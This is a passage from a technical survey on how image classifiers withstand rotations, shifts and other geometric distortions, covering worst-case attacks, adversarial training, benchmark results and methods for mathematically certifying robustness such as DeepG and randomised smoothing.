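The clearest evidence that vision systems need training specifically against the worst case comes from Engstrom and colleagues' experiments with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10%. Below, "random" means random accuracy, and "grid" means accuracy at the worst of the 775 settings on their grid.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | Random | Grid | ImageNet: clean | Random | Grid |
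|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

With augmentation, the CIFAR-10 network is as accurate on randomly rotated images as on upright ones, but for 41% of the images the grid search still finds a distortion that the network misclassifies. Worst-of-10 training hardly changes random accuracy but raises accuracy under the grid search by ten percentage points.

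On ImageNet, augmentation lowers clean accuracy by ten points and raises accuracy on the grid by less than two. Worst-of-10 training raises grid accuracy by 21 points with no loss of clean accuracy. This is odd, since worst-of-10 training also uses only rotated and shifted photographs. The loss under augmentation therefore can't be an unavoidable result of training on such images.

Rotating a picture pushes its corners out of the frame, so missing content might explain some of the failures. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, and trained new networks on these images. The standard networks still scored 6.6% on the CIFAR-10 grid and 15.4% on the ImageNet grid. Combining rotation with shifting does more damage than either alone. The original CIFAR-10 network classified 66.2% of images correctly under the worst shift, 24.7%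 under the worst rotation, and 2.8% under the worst combination.

The table is useful for comparing training methods, but its networks were ResNets from around 2017, so it is a poor guide to how well 2026 models handle rotation.

### Why gradient search misses bad rotations

Gradient search is very effective for attacks on pixel values, but it was worse than simpler searches at finding distortions that cause errors, which supports the use of random draws in worst-of-10 training. On CIFAR-10, gradient search left 62.7% of images correctly classified, while grid search left 2.8%. On ImageNet, gradient search left 63.1%, about the same as one random draw, while the worst of ten draws left 47.8%.

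Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and the sideways shift. The plots had many peaks, often low ones, and the angles that caused errors lay in scattered bands. Suppose a network misreads a photograph only between 11 and 13 degrees and again near −24. A gradient search that starts at 3 degrees may climb a small peak at 5 and stop without finding an error. The grid tests an angle every two degrees, so it would find the band at 11 to 13. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks, but also wide flat areas where the gradient gives almost no direction.

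Searches over pixel values tend to end at peaks of similar height wherever they start, so a single search gives a fair idea of the worst case. Searches over rotations and shifts are less consistent, plausibly because they can change only three numbers, while a search that can adjust thousands of pixel values has many ways to leave a low peak.

The networks that Reznik and colleagues compare fit this account. Training used only three gradient steps per image, but the best network, a transformer called Swin-L, labelled 63.9% of test images correctly after a 100-step search. AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines four attacks and is widely used as a standard, reduced this to 62.3%. That drop is far smaller than the one from 62.7% to 2.8% under rotation.

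### Voting over nearby copies

For most of the images Engstrom and colleagues examined, the network failed at only a few settings on the grid, although for a sizeable minority it failed at 20% or more. When failures are isolated, the network will probably be right at neighbouring settings. The researchers therefore made several copies of each incoming image, randomly rotated each copy by up to 15 degrees and shifted it by up to 5%, and used the label the classifier gave most often.

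Voting raised the grid accuracy of every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet network in the comparison. Networks trained on random rotations and shifts gained the most, with the largest increases from 61.7% to 76.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.9% to 47.0% on ImageNet. Networks with worst-of-10 training still scored highest, reaching 81.5% and 56.5% with voting. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, voting raised grid accuracy only from 2.8% to 7.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4%, because the votes came from rotated copies that the network handled badly.

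If an attacker rotates a picture by 30 degrees, some of the copies used in the vote may be rotated by 45 degrees. This is probably why voting helped more when the network had trained on a wider range of distortions than the attacker could use, such as rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to four pixels on CIFAR-10. With worst-of-10 training, the wider range raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two percentage points without voting and by four with it.

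### Finding the smallest transformation that causes an error

An attack can also start from the undistorted picture and look for the smallest transformation that changes the label. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, do this with an algorithm called ManiFool. Let $g(x)=F_k(x)-F_j(x)$ be the lead of the current label $k$ over a rival $j$. The gradient $\nabla g$ gives the change to each pixel that would alter this lead fastest, but no rotation or shift produces exactly that pattern. ManiFool finds the mixture of transformations that best reproduces the pattern in reverse, so that the lead shrinks:

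$$u=-(L^\top L)^{-1}L^\top\,\nabla g(x)$$

Here $L$ is the matrix used in tangent distance, whose columns give the rate at which each pixel changes as a transformation begins. The algorithm applies a small transformation in the direction $u$, recomputes $L$ and the gradient for the new image, and repeats these steps until the label changes. It runs this search for several rival labels and keeps the smallest transformation it finds. The size of a transformation is the length of the path the image follows through pixel space, divided by the Euclidean length of the original image.

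ManiFool is a gradient search, so it might fail in the same way as the search over the rotation grid. Engstrom and colleagues questioned how close it comes to the true minimum. Kanbak and colleagues had compared it with Manitest, a slower method that searches outwards over a grid of transformations. On 1,000 MNIST digits and a small network, ManiFool's average distances were 1% to 9% too long. With four parameters, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image and Manitest took 29.5.

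The two findings are compatible. ManiFool starts at the original image and can move any distance from it, whereas Engstrom and colleagues' search starts at a random setting and has to find an error within fixed limits. But the check covers only MNIST, so the doubt remains for photographs.

Kanbak and colleagues also used ManiFool for training. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and gave it one more pass through the training images, each transformed just enough to change its label. The average distance to the nearest error rose from 1.13 to 1.78. A pass through the unaltered images left it at 1.10, and a pass through images given random transformations of the same typical size as ManiFool's raised it to 1.55, about two thirds of the gain from ManiFool. After five passes through ManiFool's images, the network was also much less likely to change its label under random transformations,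 though its accuracy on ordinary test images had fallen by 0.6%.

The score of 1.78 calls for some caution, because the same search algorithm was used to produce the training images and to measure the result. A network can learn to resist the distortions that one algorithm finds and still make errors on those that another would find.

### Allowed sets too large for a grid

This problem gets worse as the allowed set grows. Barbany Mayor added shear and separate horizontal and vertical scaling to rotation and shift, which makes six parameters. Even five settings for each of the three new ones would enlarge the grid from 775 combinations to 96,875. He therefore tested MNIST networks with random draws:

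| Training | Clean accuracy | Worst of 10 draws | Worst of 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.1% | 75.9% | 39.6% |

Worst-of-10 training greatly improves accuracy in both tests. But the trained network's accuracy falls by almost half, to 39.6%, when the test uses 100 draws instead of 10, and it may well fall further with 1,000.

Barbany Mayor tried to improve the search by storing the worst transformation found so far for each training image and looking near it the next time. The search widened after a success and narrowed after a failure. With three parameters and 50 tries per step, accuracy on the 775-point grid rose from 87.2% with worst-of-10 training to 90.1%, but training took about five times as long. The method was also less dependable than simple random draws. With six parameters and ten tries, two of three training runs came close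 to worst-of-10 training and one did much worse.

Displacement fields have far more than six parameters. In a 2018 attack by Chaowei Xiao and colleagues, as Engstrom and colleagues describe it, each pixel moves separately, and the attacker searches for a field that is smooth overall and likely to cause an error. This is elastic matching with the opposite aim, since the attacker bends the picture to get the wrong label, but still has to limit the bending so that the object stays recognisable. In the ADef experiments, a largest displacement averaging about half a pixel could be enough. With 2,048 unknowns, a grid search is impossible and the attacker has to follow the gradient, which requires access to the network or a good substitute for it.

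Objects also turn in three dimensions. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues rendered three-dimensional models of familiar objects in unusual poses, such as a school bus lying on its side. A network that recognised the objects in ordinary poses mislabelled them in about 97% of the range of poses they examined. Training against such poses is harder than training against flat rotations, because a photograph does not show the far side of the object. The engineer needs a three-dimensional model of the object, or a generator that can produce one.

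### Attacks that were not in the training set

Adversarial training prepares a network for the distortions allowed during training. Engstrom and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network trained against patterns that change each pixel by a limited amount and tested it on their grid of rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 6.0%, hardly better than the standard network's 2.8%.

A real attacker can choose the type of distortion as well as its details. To account for this, Max Kaufmann and colleagues built ImageNet-UA, a test with 18 new attacks that pixel norms do not describe. Networks are not supposed to train on any of these attacks before the test. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the usual scores for pixel-bounded attacks did not capture how well a network would resist the unfamiliar ones.

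The result can look even worse when the attacker can choose from several types of distortion for each image. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2023 benchmark in which Sihui Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. In the worst case across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. This is possible because a network's answer is predictable, so an attacker can search for an image that makes it wrong, which can't be done with a random guess. The result also depends on the strongest attacks in the set, since a strong enough distortion will defeat any network.

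### Pixel-bounded attacks in 2026

Progress is easiest to follow for pixel-bounded perturbations, because RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every entry with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, an ordinary network scores 0.0%. A well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.0%, the best entry from 2020 scores 65.9%, and the current leader, from 2024, scores 73.7%.

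*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the leading network, whose training included 300 million synthetic images. It labels 93.7% of unaltered images correctly, but the attack makes it mislabel about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

Tasks with more categories are harder. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, the best figure on RobustBench is 42.7%. Reznik and colleagues give 62.3% for Swin-L on ImageNet, but with a limit of 4/255, half that used for the CIFAR collections. Their figure comes from a sample of 1,000 images, so it is uncertain by about three points either way. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports higher scores on ImageNet from a much larger network trained on a web-scale collection.

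The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind the field. Its rules also exclude some of the systems described so far. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues generally accept only classifiers that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying. Voting over random copies breaks the rule on randomness, and FoCAL's search for a typical version of the image breaks the one on optimisation. The rules exist because unusable gradients, randomness and optimisation often make a gradient attack fail without making the classifier more tolerant.

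Even within these rules, AutoAttack can overstate a network's robustness. MeanSparse, an extra operation added to the leading CIFAR-10 network, appeared to raise its score from 73.7% to 75.3%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse then lowered it to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's score. RobustBench lists both figures and ranks entries by the lower one, labelled the best known robust accuracy. Published tables may include only the higher figure. For example, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives 75.28% and names the MeanSparse version as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

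Four defences on the list, from 2019 and 2020, score between 0% and 1.4% under AutoAttack, although their designers had presented them as robust. Presumably the designers tested them with attacks that failed to find the errors. A better attack could lower the current leader's score too, and failed attacks cannot rule that out. One entry from 2020 scores 32.6% under AutoAttack and has a proof that no permitted distortion can bring its accuracy below 32.2%, so its true worst-case accuracy is known to within half a point. However, it labels only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly.

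An engineer who expects attacks should therefore define the set of allowed distortions before training, then train on the worst ones that a search can find with the available computing power. If the distortions have only two or three parameters, random sampling or a grid search works better than following the gradient, but the gradient is the only practical guide when the search covers thousands of pixel values. After training, the engineer should test the network with a stronger search of a different kind, include some types of distortion that were not used in training, and report the measured accuracy as an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

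## The case for proving tolerance mathematically

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) describes a cycle in which researchers propose a defence, others adapt an attack to it, and the defence breaks. The four leaderboard entries that scored almost zero under AutoAttack went through this cycle. A certificate ends the cycle for one image and one allowed set, because the proof covers every attack within that set, including those nobody has invented yet.

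The simplest way to prove tolerance is to test every possible distorted picture. If software rotates a picture by copying each pixel from the nearest original pixel, only a limited number of different pictures can result, and a computer can classify them all. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) reports that Kexin Pei and colleagues did this for ImageNet photographs and rotations of up to two degrees, which took 714 seconds per image. With bilinear interpolation, pixel values change continuously with the angle, so there are far too many possible pictures to check one by one.

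### Enclosing every pixel between two lines

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a method for this harder case called DeepG. As a picture turns through an angle $\theta$, the value $p(\theta)$ of each pixel follows a crooked curve. DeepG encloses every such curve between two straight lines,

$$a\theta+b\ \le\ p(\theta)\ \le\ a'\theta+b'$$

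and then works out which scores the network could give to any image that lies between the lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, set out the procedure in detail. For rotation it goes as follows:

1. **Split.** Cut the allowed range into short intervals, for example of one degree.
2. **Fit.** Rotate the image to several sample angles in the interval. For the lower line, choose the one that lies as close as possible to the pixel's sampled values, on average, without rising above any of them.
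3. **Correct.** The curve may dip below the line between samples. Compute a limit $L$ on how fast the gap between curve and line can change, cut the interval into small pieces of width $w$, and measure the gap $r$ at the middle of each piece. Nowhere in that piece can the gap be smaller than $r-Lw/2$. If the smallest of these values is negative, lower the line by that amount.
4. **Propagate.** Carry the lines through the network, layer by layer, to get a lower and an upper bound on every score.
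5. **Compare.** The image passes if the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, in every interval.

Suppose a pixel has the values 0.20, 0.24 and 0.30 at 0, 0.5 and 1 degree. The line $0.20+0.08\theta$ matches the first two values and is 0.02 below the third. In Cohen and colleagues' MNIST tests, the limit $L$ was about 0.5 per degree, half the range from black to white. If the interval is cut into 250 pieces, every angle is within 0.002 degrees of the middle of a piece, so the allowance for changes between measurements is only about 0.001.

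A simpler method would give each pixel a fixed range, but that ignores how all pixels turn together. If one pixel has the value $\theta$ and another $1-\theta$, for $\theta$ between 0 and 1, their sum is always 1. Fixed ranges would allow any sum from 0 to 2, whereas the lines keep the two values linked because both depend on the same angle.

The bounds loosen as they pass through the network. Suppose the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 2. The output follows a bent line, which the verifier has to enclose between straight lines, such as zero below and the line from (−1, 0) to (2, 2) above. At an input of 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line allows values up to 0.67. This slack builds up over many layers, so a failed check does not show that the network makes a mistake. On MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 86% of images when the rotation range was split into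 six-degree intervals and 98% with one-degree intervals. The network classified 98% of the unrotated digits correctly, so loose bounds caused every failure on a correctly labelled digit in the six-degree test.

### Super-DeepG

DeepG was slow both at fitting the lines and at correcting them. It called a linear-programming solver for each pixel, then repeatedly subdivided whichever piece had the lowest bound. In Super-DeepG, released in April 2026, Cohen and colleagues replaced both steps.

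The best lower line must touch at least one sampled value, because a line that touched none could be raised slightly to bring it closer to all of them. To fit the line, Super-DeepG therefore takes each sample in turn, computes the best slope for a line through that point with a short formula, and keeps the best result. For the correction, it cuts the interval into equal pieces from the start. A graphics processor can do all of this for every pixel at once.

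| Test | Correct, undistorted | Certified | DeepG, time per image | Super-DeepG, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 98% | 98% | 210.7 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.7 s | 7.58 s |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | 59% | 18% | does not scale | 3.73 s |

The headline speed-up of 526 times comes from the first row. It reflects both better formulas and better hardware, since DeepG has no graphics-processor version and ran on an ordinary processor. The certified shares match by design, because Cohen and colleagues chose settings at least as precise as DeepG's. Each row covers only 100 images, so the 65% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

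*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses the pixel values between bent lines, which fit more closely than straight ones. With six-degree intervals, it certified 91% of MNIST images, against 86% for Super-DeepG, but took 28.3 seconds per image instead of 1.14. Super-DeepG makes up the difference by using shorter intervals.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents FGV, a verifier fast enough to run during training, so the network can be trained to be easy to certify. On an MNIST network trained this way, FGV and Super-DeepG both certified 94% of images, but FGV took 0.002 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.17. On a CIFAR-10 network without that training, FGV never certified more than 23% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, however short the intervals,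 while Super-DeepG reached 65%. An engineer who can retrain the network may therefore prefer FGV, but Super-DeepG is the better choice for an existing network.

Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their experiments cover only classification and include no runway images. Their next step is to extend the method to locating an object in the picture.

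The networks are also small. The one for CIFAR-10 has three convolutional layers, while the ResNet-50 used for many ImageNet tests has about fifty. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the transformation. At 250 pieces per parameter, a rotation needs 250 pieces, a shift in two directions needs 62,500, and a general affine transformation with six parameters needs about $2\times10^{14}$.

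### Randomised smoothing

A large network needs a proof that does not depend on following its arithmetic. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard version in 2019. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with the network $C$, and returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_k\ \mathbb{P}\big(C(x+\eta)=k\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

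Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise in each pixel value. If the winning label's share of the vote is $p$, no added pattern with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the label that $g$ returns. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is the number that a standard normal variable stays below 99% of the time, about 2.33. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a share of 0.99, the radius is $0.5\times2.33$, or 1.16. On a CIFAR-10 image, a pattern of that length could change all 3,072 numbers by 0.021 each, or change one of them from black to white.

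Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, explain where the formula comes from. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. Among all classifiers that give the winning label a share $p$, the one easiest to attack has a flat decision boundary that cuts off the remaining $1-p$ of the cloud. An attacker who moves the image a distance $d$ straight towards this boundary moves the whole cloud with it, and the share falls to

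$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, a move of 1 lowers the share to 63%, and a move of 1.16 lowers it to half. Since this is the worst case, every other classifier with the same share is at least as safe, and no better guarantee is possible from the share alone.

The method can only estimate the share from a limited number of copies, so it uses a lower bound instead. *DeformRS* uses 100,000 copies per image and allows a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the bound is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to $3.81\sigma$. More noise raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify, so the network usually trains on noisy images.

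The certificate applies only to the vote $g$. An engineer who certifies the vote but deploys the network $C$ on its own to save time has no guarantee for the deployed system.

### Why two rotations do not equal one

A pixel-noise certificate is of little use against rotation, which can change an image greatly in pixel distance. It seems natural to randomise the angle instead, by rotating the picture by many random angles, taking a vote, and calculating a certified radius in degrees. Engstrom and colleagues found that voting over rotated copies helped in practice, but the vote can be turned into a proof only if rotating by $\gamma$ and then by $\beta$ gives exactly the same image as rotating once by $\beta+\gamma$.

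Some distortions combine into a single distortion of the same kind. Two Gaussian blurs in succession equal one stronger Gaussian blur, and two brightness changes equal one brightness change, as long as no pixel value is clipped at black or white. Li and colleagues call these distortions resolvable and certify tolerance to them by randomising the distortion's own parameter.

Rotation fails the test because of interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels each time an image is rotated. The same problem appears when a row of pixels is shifted by half a pixel at a time. The row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 after one half-pixel shift to the right, and 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 after two. A single shift of one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 instead. The difference between the two results has a Euclidean length of 0.61.

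Fischer and colleagues treat the interpolation error as if an attacker had added it. They find a limit $E$ on its length and place one vote inside another. The inner vote, over copies with pixel noise, returns the same label under any added pattern shorter than $E$, so the interpolation error cannot change the result. The outer vote, over random angles, then behaves as if rotations combined exactly. On ImageNet, the smaller version used 50 angles with 2,500 noisy copies each, so each image required 125,000 classifications and took about 100 seconds.

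TSS breaks the range of angles into many small steps. It rotates the image to each step and uses pixel noise to certify a region around each rotated copy. It then computes how much the image can change between neighbouring steps. If the certified regions are large enough to cover these changes, every angle in the range is safe.

The table shows the share of ImageNet images that each method certified for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

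| Method | Limit on the interpolation error | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | 0.95, holds for about 75% of images | 12% |
| Fischer and colleagues | 1.20, holds for about 97% | 9% |
| Fischer and colleagues | 1.35, holds for about 99% | 6% |
| Fischer and colleagues | separate limit per image, 50 angles | 11% |
| Fischer and colleagues | separate limit per image, 200 angles | 16% |
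| TSS | rigorous limit between steps | 30.4% |

The first three rows show that fewer images pass when the limit is more reliable. A higher $E$ covers more images, but the inner vote must then resist a longer pattern. The network in these rows labelled only 38% of undistorted ImageNet images correctly. On a version of ImageNet with ten broad categories, the same method certified between 50% and 61% at 30 degrees, so the network's weakness seems to matter more than the size of the pictures.

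TSS has both the higher figure and the stronger proof. On ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues estimated the interpolation error from ten random angles because a full calculation took too long. They state that their certificate therefore formally holds only against random attacks, which is a serious gap because a certificate is meant to cover attacks that are not random.

### Certifying the picture that arrives

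Rotation poses a further difficulty that added patterns do not. Suppose a certificate shows that a test image $x$ keeps its label under every rotation of up to 30 degrees. In use, the system never sees $x$, only a picture $x'$ that someone may already have rotated. With added patterns this hardly matters, because if $x'$ is within distance $R$ of $x$, then $x$ is within distance $R$ of $x'$, so a certificate around $x'$ also covers $x$. But rotating $x'$ back does not restore $x$, because interpolation has blurred it, so a certificate for rotations of $x'$ may not cover $x$.

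Most geometric certificates therefore only support a claim about averages. If 65% of test images have a certificate, about 65% of similar images should resist the attack, but the system cannot identify which ones. Fischer and colleagues certify a received picture by working backwards. For each pixel of the unknown original, they compute the range of values that could have produced the picture after an allowed rotation. They then bound the interpolation error over all these possible originals.

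The system correctly labelled 82% of MNIST digits that an attack had rotated by up to 10 degrees, and could prove for 81% that the original would have received the same label. The ranges are loose, and the results for this strongest kind of guarantee cover only MNIST.

### Certificates for any displacement field

DeformRS extends smoothing to displacement fields in general. It attaches a random arrow to every pixel, bends the image accordingly, and takes a vote over many such copies. The certificate covers every field $\tau$, smooth or crumpled, whose total length is below the radius:

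$$\|\tau\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_u \|\tau(u)\|^2}<R$$

At a radius of 2, it certified 90% of MNIST images. The main text gives 60% for CIFAR-10, while the detailed results give 69%.

A radius of 2 sounds like a two-pixel shift, but it is much less. When a 32 by 32 image shifts by two pixels, each of its 1,024 arrows has length 2, so the field has length

$$\sqrt{1024\times 2^2}=64$$

This is 32 times the certified radius. (DeformRS gives $\sqrt{2\times1024}$, or about 45, which appears to be an error but does not change the conclusion.) Within a radius of 2, an attacker could shift the whole picture by only a sixteenth of a pixel, or move about a dozen pixels by half a pixel each. DeformRS describes the deformations certified this way as generally imperceptible.

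DeformRS rescales every image to be two units wide, so noise of 0.1 units on CIFAR-10 is 1.6 pixels. Sampling limits the certified radius to $3.81\sigma$, or 6.1 pixels at this noise level. The certified share is 32% at a radius of 6 and zero at 7, which confirms that the radius is in pixels.

Restricting the deformation field to a few parameters makes it possible to certify much larger distortions. For rotation, DeformRS draws angles uniformly at random from $-\lambda$ to $\lambda$ and certifies every rotation smaller than $\lambda(p_A-p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the average probabilities of the top two labels. With $\lambda=54°$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it certifies rotations of up to 43 degrees. It certified 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 39% of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 10 degrees. A version trained on all six affine parameters certified 50.4% of CIFAR-10 images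 against a combination of 10-degree rotation, 20% scaling and a five-pixel shift.

These figures assume a more limited attacker. In DeformRS, the attacker can change the parameters of the deformation, as someone controlling the pose in a simulator might, but does not give the system an already interpolated image. This avoids the interpolation error that made rotation so hard for Fischer and colleagues, so the 39% on ImageNet is not comparable with the results for TSS.

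### Blur and pixelation

Many everyday distortions, such as zoom blur and pixelation, do not combine the way Gaussian blurs do, and some have no convenient formula. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate the distortion. One part encodes the strength $\theta$ of the blur, another encodes the image $x$, and a third turns the sum of the two codes into a blurred picture:

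$$\tau(\theta,x)=H\big(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x)\big)$$

The sum matters because smoothing theorems handle addition well. GSmooth adds random noise to the blur strength and the internal code, and derives a certified radius $R$ for the imitation. If the imitation differs from the true distortion by less than $\varepsilon$, the radius for the true distortion is at least $R(1-A\varepsilon)$, where $A$ depends on the imitating network. The proof therefore requires a limit on the imitation error that holds at every blur strength, not just at those tested.

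On CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues also attacked the certified system, so its worst-case accuracy has both a lower and an upper bound.

| Distortion | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| Rotational blur | 39.7% | 45.0% |
| Pixelation | 45.3% | 49.2% |

For defocus blur the bounds are half a point apart, so a better proof could hardly help. The system simply mislabels most of the blurred pictures, and only a better classifier would raise the figure. (Without any smoothing, a standard network scored 16.6% under the same attack.)

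### Extending a certificate with a known invariance

The same proof can certify more inputs when the network has built-in invariance. Suppose smoothing certifies all inputs in a ball around $x$, and the classifier is exactly invariant to a group of transformations. If an input outside the ball has a transformed version inside it, the classifier must give both the same label, so the certificate covers that input too. Schuchardt and Günnemann use this argument to extend the certified region to every transformed copy of every point in the ball.

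If an attacker moves the points in a point cloud by amounts $\Delta$ and the classifier ignores shifts of the whole cloud, only the part of $\Delta$ that differs from the average movement counts against the proven tolerance. For example, if the attacker moves every point 50 centimetres east and then jitters each by a few millimetres, only the jitter counts.

The argument requires the vote to have the same invariances as the network inside it. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that it does for shifts, rotations and reflections of the cloud, because the noise has the same spread in every direction, and also for any reordering of the points. A cyclic shift of an image is a reordering of its pixels, so the argument should extend to the shift-invariant networks described earlier, although Schuchardt and Günnemann did not test images. A cyclic shift by whole pixels would then use up none of the radius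 available for other changes.

### Searching for the worst transformation

GeoRobust, which Fu Wang and colleagues published in 2023, applies search to the same problem. It looks for the combination of rotation, shift and scaling that most reduces the correct label's lead. The search concentrates on regions that could contain a worse combination, given a limit on how fast the scores can change. Because GeoRobust needs only the network's outputs, it can handle large ImageNet classifiers.

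If the limit is correct, such a search can eventually prove that no worse setting remains. But testing a finite number of settings cannot establish the limit, because the scores might drop sharply between two tested settings. This is a realistic worry for rotation, where Engstrom and colleagues found errors in narrow, scattered bands. Cohen and colleagues classify a related search method from 2025 as unsound for their purposes. Unless the limit comes from an analysis of the network itself, it is safer to treat the result as a strong attack than as a proof.

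### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only its allowed set. A proof for rotations of up to 30 degrees does not rule out an error at 31 degrees, or one caused by a faint pattern on the upright image. Two separate certificates, one for rotation and one for shifts, do not cover a picture that is both rotated and shifted. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, the combination was far more damaging than either change alone. DeepG's linear bounds can handle combinations, but the computation required rises steeply with each added parameter. Fischer and colleagues use a theorem that often does not apply to combinations.

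The proof shows only that a label stays the same, so certified accuracy also requires the label to be correct. This excludes the 26% of CIFAR-10 images that Cohen and colleagues' network mislabelled, however stable their labels.

Keeping the same label can be a mistake if the range of allowed distortions is too wide. One DeformRS network has a certified accuracy of 87.5% on MNIST for rotations of up to 150 degrees. A 6 certified for that range keeps the label "6" even at angles where many people would read it as a 9.

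Smoothing also has a small chance of certifying an image wrongly, because it estimates the vote from samples. DeformRS sets this chance at 0.1% per image, and Fischer and colleagues set it at 1%. Over 10,000 images, those rates allow an average of up to 10 and 100 false certificates, respectively. Linear bounds don't have this sampling risk, but any proof also depends on the program that computes it being correct. Fischer and colleagues had to correct their published results after the TSS team pointed out a bug in their code.

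Proof is the right tool when a wrong label could do serious harm and the engineer can describe the likely distortion with a few numbers, such as the tilt of a camera on a fixed mount. The designer should first choose the range of distortions to allow, checking that people would still give the same label at its limits, and then train a network that is easy to certify for that range. Linear bounds suit small networks and distortions with one or two parameters. For larger networks, smoothing is a better fit if the system has time to run thousands of classifications per image and can accept a small risk of error. Running a strong attack is also useful, because the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is the most that a better proof could add.

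## Does tolerance of random distortion carry over to chosen distortion?

Testing a network on a few random distortions of each image takes far less computation than running a strong attack or computing a certificate. This test would be enough if a network that tolerates random distortion also tolerated distortion chosen by an attacker.

Some researchers treat random and chosen distortion as separate problems, because a network can do very well on the first and fail completely on the second. Others argue that both kinds of failure come from the same errors, which random noise seldom hits but an attacker finds directly. When the distortion is a pattern added to the image, both views rest on much the same geometry, but that geometry does not extend to rotations and shifts.

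### Networks that resist noise but not attacks

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks trained in 13 different ways. The table shows three versions of one design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The noise columns give the share of noisy copies that the network still labels correctly. In each copy, every pixel value changes by a random amount up to the stated limit.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
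|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Training on noise helps against noise but not against the attack, while adversarial training helps against both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models trained to resist attacks generally tolerate random noise too, but that tolerance of random noise does not generally bring resistance to attacks.

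The noise columns favour the adversarially trained network because they leave out every image that a network already mislabels without noise, and the adversarially trained network mislabels many more of those. If all test images count, the network trained on noise gets about 93% right at the lower noise level and the adversarially trained one about 84%. At the higher level, the network trained on noise gets about 66% right and the adversarially trained one about 80%.

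### Why random noise seldom reaches the boundary

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how large this gap should be. Suppose the boundary between the current label and its rival is flat, so that the label's lead is $g(x)=w\cdot x+b$. The margin, measured straight against $w$, is then

$$r=\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|}$$

Now move along a random direction $v$ of length 1 instead, forwards or backwards, whichever reduces the lead. If $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $w$, each unit of movement changes the lead by only $\|w\|\,|\cos\theta|$, so the distance to the boundary is

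$$t=\frac{r}{|\cos\theta|}$$

In $d$ dimensions, the squares of the $d$ components of $v$ add up to 1. A random direction favours none of them, so each square averages $1/d$. The component along $w$ is $\cos\theta$, which is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt d$, and

$$t\approx\sqrt d\;r$$

A random pattern has to be about 55 times as long as the worst one to change the label of a CIFAR-10 image ($d=3{,}072$). For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels ($d=150{,}528$), the factor is 388. If a chosen pattern of total length 0.2 is enough to change the label, random noise has to change every value by about 0.2 to do the same.

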